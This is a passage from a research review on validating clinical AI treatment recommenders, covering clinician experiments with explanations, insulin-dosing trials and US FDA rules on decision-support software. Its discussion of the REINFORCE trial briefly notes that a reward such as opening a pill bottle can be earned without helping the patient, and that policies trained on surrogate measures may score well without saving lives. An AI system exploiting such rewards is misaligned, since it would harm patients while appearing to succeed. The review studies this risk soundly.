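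*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) uses a standard counterexample, a model that rates pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. In the training records they did die less often, because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A doctor who could read this rule would see at once that using it to decide whom to admit is dangerous. The model would probably pass an ordinary test on held-out records, since they contain the same pattern. London's position therefore needs evidence from the model's intended use, which for a treatment recommender usually means a trial.

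Most of the experiments on clinicians test whether post-hoc explanations help people judge a model's advice, so they are most relevant to the claim by Ghassemi and colleagues. They provide little evidence about Rudin's proposal unless one of the models is readable, and they can't settle London's claim because they don't measure patient outcomes.

### Whether an explanation adds to the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues chose four cases in which the system's advice differed from what most clinicians in the records had done. Each participant treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw the recommendation as text. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the recommendation. For the fourth, they saw a chart of five possible treatments with the system's score for each.

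Participants agreed with the system on both fluids and vasopressors about 42% of the time, whichever version they saw. Without any advice, they would have agreed with it in 33% of decisions. Each figure comes from 24 decisions, so the difference is two decisions. Participants rated the system 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with text alone, but they did not follow it more often. Because everyone saw the versions in the same order, growing familiarity could also explain some of the change in ratings.

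Many participants followed only part of a recommendation. Seven ignored the advice throughout, three accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two accepted some part of it every time. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. For example, they accepted the fluids but not the vasopressor, or delayed one of the drugs for a couple of hours. Agreement with the usual choice of senior physicians fell from 63% without AI to 50% with it, though this could be chance. Most of the decisions that differed from the usual choice did not fully match the system's advice either.

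This creates a problem for validation, because off-policy evaluation assumes that clinicians follow the target policy completely. If they follow only part of it, patients receive treatment that matches neither the policy nor ordinary care, and that nobody has evaluated. The problem is probably smaller for an imitation-learned model, since its advice will more often match what the clinician already planned to do.

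Nagendran and colleagues measured doses instead of agreement. Their 86 doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer, with the first four for practice. For the other 12, the doctors saw the patient's data alone, with the doses other doctors had given, with the AI Clinician's dose, or with that dose and an explanation. Seeing the AI dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without help, compared with 85 when the explanation was added. The pattern was the same for vasopressor doses. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice.

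Neither experiment gave clinicians a full explanation of an RL policy. The AI Clinician first assigns a patient to one of 750 groups and then looks up the best-scoring treatment for that group. The SHAP chart explained only the first step, as did Nagendran and colleagues' explanation, which listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the group. These could show a doctor why the system grouped two patients together, but not why it recommended a vasopressor for them. Sivaraman and colleagues' chart of five treatments showed the scores from the second step but not the reasons for them, and it did not raise agreement either. The results suggest that partial explanations like these have little effect on what clinicians do, while a fuller account of why a treatment should help might have more.

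There is also no agreed correct dose for sepsis, so neither study could show whether explanations improved decisions. Three other experiments compared clinicians' answers with a reference standard. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, had eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 cases and compared those doses with the ones three specialists set.

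| Experiment | Measure | No AI | AI advice | AI advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Diagnostic accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| He and colleagues | Average gap from specialists' dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

In each row, results were slightly better with the explanation, but for the neurosurgeons and the insulin doses the gain over plain advice was not statistically significant. The clinicians in the insulin study saw the same cases three times, at least a week apart, with the explanation always last, so part of their improvement may come from practice. Their confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then 8.5. Among the senior clinicians, confidence rose although accuracy barely changed, which resembles the false reassurance that Ghassemi and colleagues describe.

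The way He and colleagues made their explanations is also relevant to Rudin's objection. They began with a method related to SHAP that also estimates how pairs of inputs act together. Some of its output contradicted medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's glucose had risen after a cut in insulin, and the explanation treated this as a reason to give less insulin. Three specialists helped write constraints that ruled out such statements, and the overlap between the specialists' main reasons and the top ten items in the explanation rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the constraints changed only the explanation, not the dosing model. If the model did respond to that pattern in the wrong direction, the corrected explanation would hide the fault from the clinician.

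### When the advice is wrong

Explanations matter most for safety when the model is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this case by showing each clinician three predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas the model had relied on. For the biased models, those areas included irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age.

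The biased predictions cut accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the baseline of 73.0%. When heat maps were added, the loss was 9.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better, so the study rules out a full recovery of the lost accuracy but not a substantial one. Many participants may not have known what to look for, since nearly 67% were unaware that a model could be systematically biased, Healthcare Dive reported. Clinicians who don't know this have little reason to question a pneumonia model that highlights the spine.

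This kind of bias is a particular risk for models that imitate clinicians. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those diagnoses could learn that women are at lower risk of heart failure, and its advice would look familiar to the clinicians who use it.

Some explanations make wrong advice more convincing. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to review 80 chest X-rays each, with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. Participants liked the written explanations best. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

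When the advice was wrong, participants given written explanations were about 6 points less accurate than those given heat maps and 7 points less accurate than those given both. Wrong advice was most misleading when its explanation contained mostly correct statements about the image, since people could check the statements, find them true and accept the conclusion. The text generator had learned from radiologists' reports by supervised learning, so it reproduced their expert tone even when the advice was wrong. Heat maps and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice with no explanation when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice.

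He and colleagues ran a similar check on insulin. For ten cases, they shuffled the explanations so that they no longer made medical sense, and did not tell the clinicians. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, mainly among junior clinicians, who had also gained the most from the proper explanations. The clinicians who rely most on explanations therefore seem to be the least able to tell when one is faulty.

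Advice about treatment can go wrong in the same way. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs et al., 2021) paired patient descriptions with antidepressant recommendations that were either correct or deliberately poor, as judged by five specialists in psychiatric drugs. Nagendran and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations did not protect clinicians from the poor recommendations.

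Physicians did better against extreme errors in a realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians each treated six sepsis patients in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. They saw invented AI recommendations, four safe and two unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to give them automatically. Including cases in which the physician asked for a second opinion raises the unsafe figure to 92%, but physicians had asked for one in 40% of cases before they saw any advice.

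These figures probably make human oversight look more effective than it is. The unsafe doses were extreme by design, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could overstate how often physicians would step in. Physicians still failed to stop about one in six, even with no time pressure and no other patients waiting. Every recommendation came with four explanations, including the expected change in mortality and the most influential training examples. Since nobody saw the advice without explanations, the experiment can't show whether they helped.

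In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed data from eye-tracking glasses worn by 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, and most of the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. The four explanations received an average of 94 looks each with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a rise of about a quarter that the sample was too small to distinguish from chance. The physicians did look at the explanations, but there is no sign that they turned to them to work out what was wrong with the advice.

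Another option is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with 259 clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. Without AI, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time, and they did significantly worse when they saw inaccurate predictions. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy recovered to 55%, which was not significantly different from 62%. Withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more patients who needed treatment, especially if they had no experience with AI. They may have assumed that no prediction meant nothing was wrong.

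### A readable model against an opaque one

Few experiments let clinicians use a model they can read in full. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (Gomez, Breininger and colleagues, 2024) did so with 87 optometrists, who decided how urgently patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, needed to see a specialist. One model was a neural network, shown either alone or with the three inputs that SHAP ranked highest. The other was a scorecard whose calculation an optometrist can check in full by hand. It starts at 470 points and subtracts points for each risk factor, and any score below 395 means a referral within three months. In one example, the patient lost 9, 55, 19, 28 and 17 points, which left 342.

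Gomez and colleagues picked 20 cases where the two models gave identical advice, so only the presentation differed. The advice was correct in 80% of these cases. Each optometrist judged five cases in each condition.

| | No AI | Network alone | Network with SHAP | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Accepted the wrong advice | – | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Preferred this option | 12.7% | 2.3% | 31% | 54% |

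The optometrists strongly preferred the scorecard, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three kinds of AI support. They accepted wrong advice significantly more often with the SHAP list than with no explanation. The scorecard's rate of 85% did not differ reliably from either of these, and each person saw only one wrong recommendation per condition. The experiment supports the warning about post-hoc explanations, but does not clearly show that a readable model protects people from its mistakes.

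The experiment was also a narrow test of Rudin's proposal, because Gomez and colleagues chose cases on which the models agreed, so the scorecard could not give better advice than the network. On a separate test set, the scorecard was less accurate overall (71%, against 77% for the network), but it identified 69% of the patients who went on to have surgery within three months, while the network identified only 35%. The scorecard may well be the better tool for catching urgent cases. Readability also has uses that this experiment didn't measure, such as letting a hospital's specialists find a rule like the one about asthma before anyone uses the model.

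Both models learned from surgeons' decisions about when to operate, and the experiment used the same decisions as the correct answers. It therefore compared two ways of presenting what clinicians did, and did not involve RL. None of the other experiments compares an imitation-learned recommender with an RL one either. The closest comparison comes from Nagendran and colleagues, who showed doctors the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, which is roughly what an imitation model estimates. Seeing this range shifted fluid doses by 70 millilitres an hour, compared with 90 for the AI Clinician, and only the AI's effect was statistically significant. But the doctors saw their peers' doses as a spread on a chart and the AI's as a single number, and the AI often recommended a different amount from what peers had given, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect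 of the training method.

The doctors found peer and AI doses more useful together. Trainees rated a side-by-side display of the two at 2.98 out of 5 and senior doctors rated it at 2.39, compared with 2.22 and 1.97 for the explanations. Sivaraman and colleagues saw a similar effect with their chart of five treatments, which was coloured by how often clinicians had used each one. One physician who had planned to restart a vasopressor gave fluids instead after seeing how few others would have restarted it. The case had no right answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether this was good judgement or mere conformity.

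## Trials in patients

A randomised trial avoids the main problems of judging a policy from old records. Researchers randomly assign patients to treatment guided by the model or to a comparison treatment, then compare outcomes. Random assignment should make unrecorded details, such as missed meals, about equally common in both groups. Every patient assigned to the model also counts towards the result, however unusual the model's advice. Only about four of 1,000 past patients had received treatment matching the unconventional six-step policy described earlier, whereas a trial that assigned 100 patients to that policy could use the outcomes of all 100.

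The size of the trial doesn't depend on how developers trained the model either. For an outcome measured on a continuous scale, planners often estimate the number of patients in each group as

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference that the trial must be able to detect or rule out. The two constants give a 2.5% risk of wrongly declaring success and an 80% chance of succeeding if the planners' assumptions are right. They would enter the same numbers for a short decision tree as for a neural network trained by RL.

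However, a hospital and its ethics committee must agree to let the model influence treatment before a trial starts, and they will want evidence that it is reasonably safe. Advice that resembles ordinary care is easier to defend, so models that imitate clinicians keep some of their advantage. Developers of both kinds of model have still run trials in patients, mostly by choosing a narrow task or having a clinician approve each dose.

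### Copying a controller instead of a clinician

An artificial pancreas for type 1 diabetes combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that keeps adjusting the dose. One algorithm, from the University of Virginia, uses model predictive control. It forecasts the patient's glucose under different insulin doses and searches for the one that should keep glucose closest to its target. The search takes computing power, which is limited in a device as small as a pump.

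Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the university trained a neural network, the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, to give the same doses without the search. Their training data covered about 4.5 million simulated days of treatment by the original algorithm, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, which reviews seven randomised trials. The network took 1.4 milliseconds to calculate a dose, compared with 8.3 for the original.

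This is behaviour cloning with a computer program as the expert, which removes most of the difficulties of copying doctors. The program always gives the same answer for the same inputs, while two doctors may not. It uses no bedside knowledge that is missing from the data. Developers can also use it to calculate a dose in any simulated situation, including dangerous ones that careful clinicians rarely allow.

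Researchers can also test the copy directly against the original algorithm. Kovatchev and colleagues ran both on identical inputs and found that the recommended insulin rates differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. Even if every difference had been in the same direction, the total would be only about 0.6 units over 20 hours.

The trial in patients used a crossover design, so each person served as their own comparison. Fifteen adults who already used automated insulin delivery spent two consecutive 20-hour sessions at a hotel, one on each algorithm, in random order. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which was 86% with the network and 87% with the original. After adjustment for glucose at the start of the session, the difference was 0.63 percentage points, or about eight minutes in 20 hours. Time below 70 mg/dL was about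 2% with both.

Kovatchev and colleagues presented their method as a new regulatory and clinical paradigm. Reviewers often hesitate over neural networks because nobody can see how they reach a dose. If a network closely reproduces an algorithm that reviewers already understand, much of the evidence about the original should also apply to the copy. The developer can then show how closely the two agree and run a short trial to confirm it, instead of proving from scratch that the network's treatment strategy is sound.

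The argument is persuasive for a faithful copy, but it is the researchers' proposal, not a regulator's ruling. The original algorithm in this trial was itself experimental, so there was no evidence from an authorised product to support the network. The trial was also too small to establish noninferiority formally. There could still be rare large errors despite an average difference of only 0.031 units an hour, and these would matter most to a patient whose glucose was already low.

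*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) checked for such errors in a later system, whose network takes up about 11 kilobytes, roughly 300 times less than the previous version. In past data, 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and the two did not differ at all when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. These figures are more reassuring than an average because they cover nearly the whole range of errors and the situation in which extra insulin would do most harm. Six adults then used the system at home for a week.

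The argument also depends on the network remaining a copy of the original. In the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), Kovatchev looks forward to a network that learns from the data of the person wearing it. That might well improve treatment, but each change would make the network less like the original, so evidence about the original would apply less to it.

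### Bringing RL-DITR to the ward

RL-DITR, the insulin system from Shanghai, has no existing algorithm to match. Wang and colleagues trained its policy jointly on rewards in real patients' records, rewards in sequences generated by the patient model, and the doses that clinicians gave. The training formula weighted the three parts equally, but they did not necessarily influence the result equally. To recommend a day's insulin, the system looks seven steps ahead, keeps the ten most promising plans at each step and chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward.

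Every stage of this process depends on the patient model, whose glucose predictions were off by about 38 mg/dL on average. Wang and colleagues reported that RL-DITR scored better than other methods in off-policy evaluation. They tested the system in four stages, two on past records and two with patients on the ward, rather than ask doctors to rely on the off-policy result.

The first was the comparison described earlier, in which its doses were closer to three specialists' doses than junior physicians' doses were, but not as close as senior physicians'. About 81% of its doses changed in the same direction as the specialists' and were within 20% of them. The test couldn't show how the other 19% would have affected a patient.

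The second stage used records from a hospital that had not supplied training data. Specialists compared the system's plan with the treating doctor's plan for 40 cases, without knowing which was which. They preferred the system's plan 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% of the time when they repeated the comparison at least two weeks later. This test is more useful for an RL system than measuring agreement with the treating doctor, because the system can be rated above the doctor, but it still relies on what the specialists expected to happen.

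In the third stage, the hospital connected RL-DITR to its live records, and doctors at the bedside reviewed 40 recommendations for 20 patients. They considered about 70% acceptable. They adopted the system's advice less often at first, but adoption reached 77.5% when they repeated the review after at least two weeks of working with it. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. That trust may be justified, but familiarity alone could have produced the increase.

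They ran the 16-patient trial only after that. The system recommended insulin for up to five days, and a physician confirmed the regimen twice daily. Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 mg/dL in the last 24. Time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

The trial had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from RL-DITR. The patients had been admitted with poorly controlled diabetes and were now receiving regular hospital meals and daily attention to their insulin. When Wang and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that clinicians adjusting insulin would lower average glucose by about 45 mg/dL, and they observed about the same fall with RL-DITR. The result suggests that doctors can use the system without obvious harm, but not that patients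 did better than they would have under ordinary specialist care.

The trial also can't separate the effects of RL and imitation, since RL-DITR learned from both. To measure what the rewards contributed, researchers would need to compare it with a version trained only to match clinicians' doses.

### The 149-patient trial

In 2025, several of the same researchers published a much stronger trial of an insulin system at the same hospital and two others in Shanghai. Ying and colleagues call the system iNCDSS and describe it only as AI-based. A reader could easily assume it is RL-DITR and conclude that RL had matched senior doctors in a randomised trial.

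The available documents suggest that iNCDSS is a different system from RL-DITR. Ying and colleagues don't cite the RL-DITR paper. For the development of iNCDSS, they cite an earlier paper by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, which describes a model trained with XGBoost, a supervised method that adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. The trial's *Study protocol* also names XGBoost and gives the system's purpose as mimicking how senior endocrinologists adjust insulin. MedPath, a site that republishes trial registrations, dates the system to 2019, about two years before RL-DITR went live in the hospital.

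| | iNCDSS | RL-DITR |
|---|---|---|
| Records used for development | 3,275 patients | 12,981 patients |
| Training method | Supervised learning from clinicians' doses | RL combined with supervised learning from clinicians' doses |
| First trial, without a comparison group | 23 patients | 16 patients |
| Recommendations adopted in that trial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Average glucose, first and last 24 hours | 204 and 142 mg/dL | 200 and 155 mg/dL |

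The evidence therefore shows that iNCDSS was trained by imitation, so the 149-patient trial is evidence for imitation and shouldn't count as a trial of RL. However, the model is too complex to read, because XGBoost typically builds many trees.

Ying and colleagues recruited adults with type 2 diabetes admitted to endocrinology wards for poorly controlled glucose. On the first day, a physician chose each patient's type of insulin and starting dose. For the next five days, 75 patients received doses based on iNCDSS's recommendations, and 74 received doses set by senior physicians with more than ten years' experience. All the patients wore glucose sensors to measure the outcome, but neither they nor their doctors could use the readings to guide treatment.

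This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is worse than its comparator by no more than a margin set in advance. Ying and colleagues set the margin at 6 percentage points of time in range, or 86 minutes a day. They expected a standard deviation of 12 points, so the formula gives 63 patients in each group. Their target was 142 patients in total, to allow for dropouts.

Time in range averaged 76.4% with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the senior physicians. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in favour of iNCDSS, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. At the lower end of that interval, patients would spend about 39 minutes a day less in range, which is well inside the noninferiority margin. Including patients who didn't follow the plan can make two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes noninferiority easier to show. But Ying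 and colleagues found much the same result when they analysed only the 136 patients who had followed it.

The trial was less likely to meet its margin than planned because patients varied more than expected, with a standard deviation of between 16 and 17 points. With that much variation, a trial of this size would meet the margin only about 58% of the time if the two kinds of care were equally good. This trial met it partly because the observed difference happened to favour iNCDSS. Showing that an advantage of 2.7 points was real would take roughly 600 patients in each group.

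Most of the other measures were similar too. Glucose before breakfast was lower with iNCDSS (131 vs. 142 mg/dL), but this was one of many secondary comparisons that Ying and colleagues treat as exploratory. Patients in the iNCDSS group also received less insulin, but that difference disappeared after adjustment for starting doses, so it doesn't show that the system found a more efficient treatment.

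The natural goal for an imitation-learned model is to do no worse than senior physicians. In earlier tests, iNCDSS's doses were typically within about 7% of those clinicians ordered. In the trial, patients treated with iNCDSS's doses did about as well as patients of experienced specialists, which agreement with past records could not have shown.

The trial also gives some evidence of how well the model works over time and in new places. According to the *Study protocol*, the training records came from one hospital and ended in October 2018, and recruitment began three years later at that hospital and two others. Changes in practice during that time could have made an imitation model outdated, but its overall performance suggests that they had not, at least for patients like these. The trial's 149 patients were too few to reveal a problem confined to one hospital or a small group of patients.

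### The person who accepts the advice

Physicians adopted 752 of iNCDSS's 760 recommendations (98.9%), so the trial tested doses very close to the model's own. This avoided the problem Sivaraman and colleagues saw in sepsis, where clinicians accepted parts of the advice and created treatments that nobody had evaluated.

It also means the trial provides little evidence about human oversight. Physicians rejected eight recommendations in total, and the published results don't show whether they were dangerous. If iNCDSS made few serious errors, physicians had few to catch. With a less reliable model, they might have to catch many more, and it is unknown whether they could.

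The patients had further protection that an ordinary ward might not provide. Under the *Study protocol*, two senior doctors who were not treating either group reviewed the system's advice if a finger-prick reading fell below 54 mg/dL or rose above 360. If they disagreed with the advice, the patient left the trial and a physician took over the dosing. Good results under these safeguards don't show that the model would be safe without them.

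Patients can be less willing than doctors to accept a system's suggestions. ABC4D suggests mealtime insulin doses by adapting what worked in a patient's similar past meals. According to the review of randomised trials, adults with type 1 diabetes accepted 78.7% of its suggestions in one trial, compared with 93.5% of those from an ordinary dose calculator. ABC4D did not increase the time patients' blood glucose stayed in the target range. It's hard to tell whether its suggestions were no better or whether patients didn't follow them closely enough to benefit.

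The review's most striking improvement came from a system with no learned treatment policy. Patients with type 2 diabetes told an Amazon Alexa voice assistant their morning glucose reading, and it told them how to change their long-acting insulin using rules approved by clinicians. After eight weeks, 81.3% had reached their glucose goal, compared with 25.0% of patients under standard care. The assistant changed doses an average of 7.3 times per patient, while clinicians in the comparison group made 1.6 changes. The trial was small and relied on self-reported readings, but the large gap suggests that adjusting insulin often enough can matter more than how developers arrived at the dosing rule.

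In a trial published in 2020, Revital Nimri and colleagues had tested frequent adjustment against a more demanding comparison. They recruited 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps. Every three weeks for six months, half received new pump settings from an automated system, which was authorised for marketing in the United States, and half received them from physicians at specialist centres. Time in range was 50.2% with the system and 51.6% with the physicians, so the system met the test for noninferiority. All three serious diabetes-related events occurred in the physicians' group, but three events are too few to show that the system was safer.

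That trial lasted far longer than the five days of the iNCDSS trial and took place in patients' everyday lives. The physicians in the comparison group also adjusted settings every three weeks, more often than many patients could expect from a clinic. Matching them is therefore a better result than it might seem from the similar percentages. Neither group did especially well, since both spent about half their time outside the target range.

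### RL with less dangerous choices

Randomised trials have tested RL for choosing how to support patients rather than how much of a drug to give. John Piette and colleagues published one in 2022, with 278 chronic back pain patients. All were due to receive ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change thoughts and habits that make pain harder to live with. In the comparison group, a therapist offered each patient ten 45-minute telephone sessions.

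In the other group, patients answered short daily automated calls about their step counts and other signs of progress. An RL system used their answers to recommend the next week's contact: a 45-minute call with the therapist, a 15-minute call, or a recorded message from the therapist. The system was learning when a patient could manage with less of a therapist's time.

Patients in the RL group did no worse than the comparison group on a 24-point scale of disability from back pain. After three months, they scored 0.72 points better on average, with a confidence interval from 2.06 points better to 0.62 points worse. After six months, 37% had improved by a clinically meaningful amount, compared with 19% in the comparison group. The RL programme used less than half as much therapist time.

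A patient who needed a conversation but received a recorded message may have a bad week, but the system can offer a longer call the next week. It is therefore acceptable for the system to learn by trying different choices on patients instead of relying on old records.

The REINFORCE trial, which Julie Lauffenburger and colleagues published in 2024, used RL to choose text messages encouraging people with type 2 diabetes to take their tablets. The messages varied in features such as tone and whether they mentioned how well the person had been doing. Electronic pill bottles recorded each opening, and the system learned which kinds of message seemed to work for each person. Among 60 participants, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher in the RL group after adjustment, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1.

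The comparison group received no messages, so the benefit could have come from getting any regular reminder. The trial can't show that RL chose better messages than a fixed schedule or random selection would have. The measure of success also has a weakness, because a person can open a bottle without swallowing the tablet. Here that would only make the system look better than it was, but in a system that controlled a drug's dose, a reward so easy to earn without helping the patient could cause harm.

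Unlike the insulin trials, the two trials also evaluate a whole learning procedure rather than one finished policy, because a system that keeps learning may treat the last patient differently from the first. A hospital that later installed the final version would be using a policy that few of the trial's patients had received.

Researchers are starting to add RL to an existing controller for automated insulin delivery. Syfrah, which republishes trial registrations, lists a crossover trial that began in February 2025 and aimed to recruit 16 people with type 1 diabetes. The trial compares an automated insulin system from the University of Virginia with the same system plus an RL-trained module for "bolus priming", which means giving some insulin early when glucose appears to be rising after a meal. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists the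 trial as still enrolling.

This design should show whether the RL module itself affects glucose control, which the RL-DITR trial couldn't. The two treatments differ only in that module, so any reliable difference in glucose control would be due to it. With 16 people, the trial will probably detect only a fairly large effect. The university is also recruiting for a study in which adults use a version with "AI" bolus priming for about nine weeks, according to UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*. A study of that length is more likely to include unusual meals, illness and equipment faults, which could expose weaknesses.

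### Short trials and rare harms

Most of the insulin trials were too short to measure the benefits that matter most to patients. Doctors control glucose mainly to prevent damage to the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart, which develops over years. Time in range over five days is a reasonable guide to whether the doses were suitable that week, but it can't show whether the model would control glucose for a year, or whether clinicians would keep checking its advice once they were used to it.

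Small trials also provide little evidence about rare harms. None of the 75 patients in the iNCDSS group had severe hypoglycaemia, but if the true risk were 4% per patient, there would still be about a 5% chance of no cases in a group that size. The trial can't confidently rule out a risk of nearly 1 in 25, which would be unacceptable in a hospital that treated thousands of such patients a year. The RL-DITR trial, with 16 patients, can't rule out a risk of about 1 in 6.

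The choice of ward and patients limits how far the results of the iNCDSS trial generalize. Diabetes specialists cared for the patients, and Ying and colleagues excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, serious infections or planned surgery. They also did not study patients on steroids, which raise glucose, or patients fed through a tube or a drip. Such patients are common on general wards, where doctors have less experience with insulin and would benefit most from good advice. A model trained on endocrinology records is also most likely to be wrong about these patients.

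DecenTrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* describes a trial under way in that setting, comparing glucose control and adverse events in patients who expect to stay in hospital for at least five days. If an imitation-learned model did better there than the ward's usual doctors, it would support the idea that copying specialists can spread their skill to places without specialists.

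Insulin dosing is unusually easy to test in trials. A sensor measures the outcome every few minutes, most patients need several doses a day, and a doctor can see within hours that a dose was too high. In sepsis, the most important outcome is survival, which can be recorded only once per patient. Of the sepsis patients Matsson and colleagues studied, 85.8% survived, and they estimated that keeping to the three most common treatments would raise this to 87.6%. A trial would need about 5,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The diuretic policy that Lee and colleagues developed with RL was estimated to lower mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, and a trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to detect that.

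Researchers could run smaller trials by measuring blood pressure or organ function instead of deaths. Those measures respond sooner, but a drug can improve them without helping the patient survive. A policy trained to improve them would be especially likely to do well in such a trial, whether or not it saved lives.

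## When United States law lets software go unreviewed

In the United States, a developer can sell some software that recommends treatments without running a trial or showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any evidence. The FDA reviews medical devices, and in December 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device. Developers therefore have to work out whether their software is a device before they ask what evidence it needs.

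Congress set out the conditions in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the current official interpretation. The agency issued it on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, so developers can take a different approach if it satisfies the statute.

Neither the exemption nor the guidance mentions imitation learning or RL. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls the guidance silent on AI, although the FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might describe. A model's training method can therefore affect its legal status only indirectly.

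### The four criteria

Decision support falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
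3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A measurement can count as medical information or as a pattern depending on how often it is taken. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that suggests several intravenous fluids from a hospital patient's daily blood tests can be exempt from regulation as a device, while software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings is a device. The agency accepts that the two categories lie on a continuum, and a developer whose model uses readings taken every few hours may not know whether they count as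 a pattern.

The relevance of medical information must also be supported by what the FDA calls "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed research. For example, the agency says it would continue to oversee a heart disease prediction tool that used genetic variants with no established relevance. A model can therefore lose the exemption by using an unfamiliar measurement, even one that makes it more accurate.

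The criterion on recommendations covers only software for professionals, so software that advises patients or their carers remains a device. Software that lists treatment options, ranked or not, can qualify, but software that gives one specific treatment output or replaces the professional's judgement does not.

### Letting a clinician check the basis

Of the criteria, the one on independent review relates most closely to the claim that simple models are easier to approve. The table summarises what the FDA recommends telling clinicians and gives an example of what a developer might supply for the decision tree that Matsson and colleagues trained to predict arthritis treatment.

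| Subject | What the clinician should learn | Possible entry for the arthritis tree |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use, users and patients | Helping doctors choose the next drug for patients who have started a biologic or targeted drug |
| Inputs | The information needed, how to obtain it, its relevance and the quality required | The current drug and every other item the tree uses |
| Method | A plain-language summary of the general approach | The tree groups similar patients and ranks drugs by how often doctors chose them |
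| Data | Whether the data represent the clinician's own patients, and whether developers used separate data for validation | 1,565 patients from an American registry, with separate training and test sets |
| Validation results | Results of clinical studies, including groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely | How well the tree predicts doctors' choices, and how uncertain the estimated outcomes are |
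| Individual patient | Relevant details of the case, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | The share of similar patients who received each drug, and any missing test results |

The developer can put most of this in the labelling, but details about the individual patient must appear in the software's output. The FDA adds that knowing how the software applied its logic to a patient will help a clinician understand the recommendation. Developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information.

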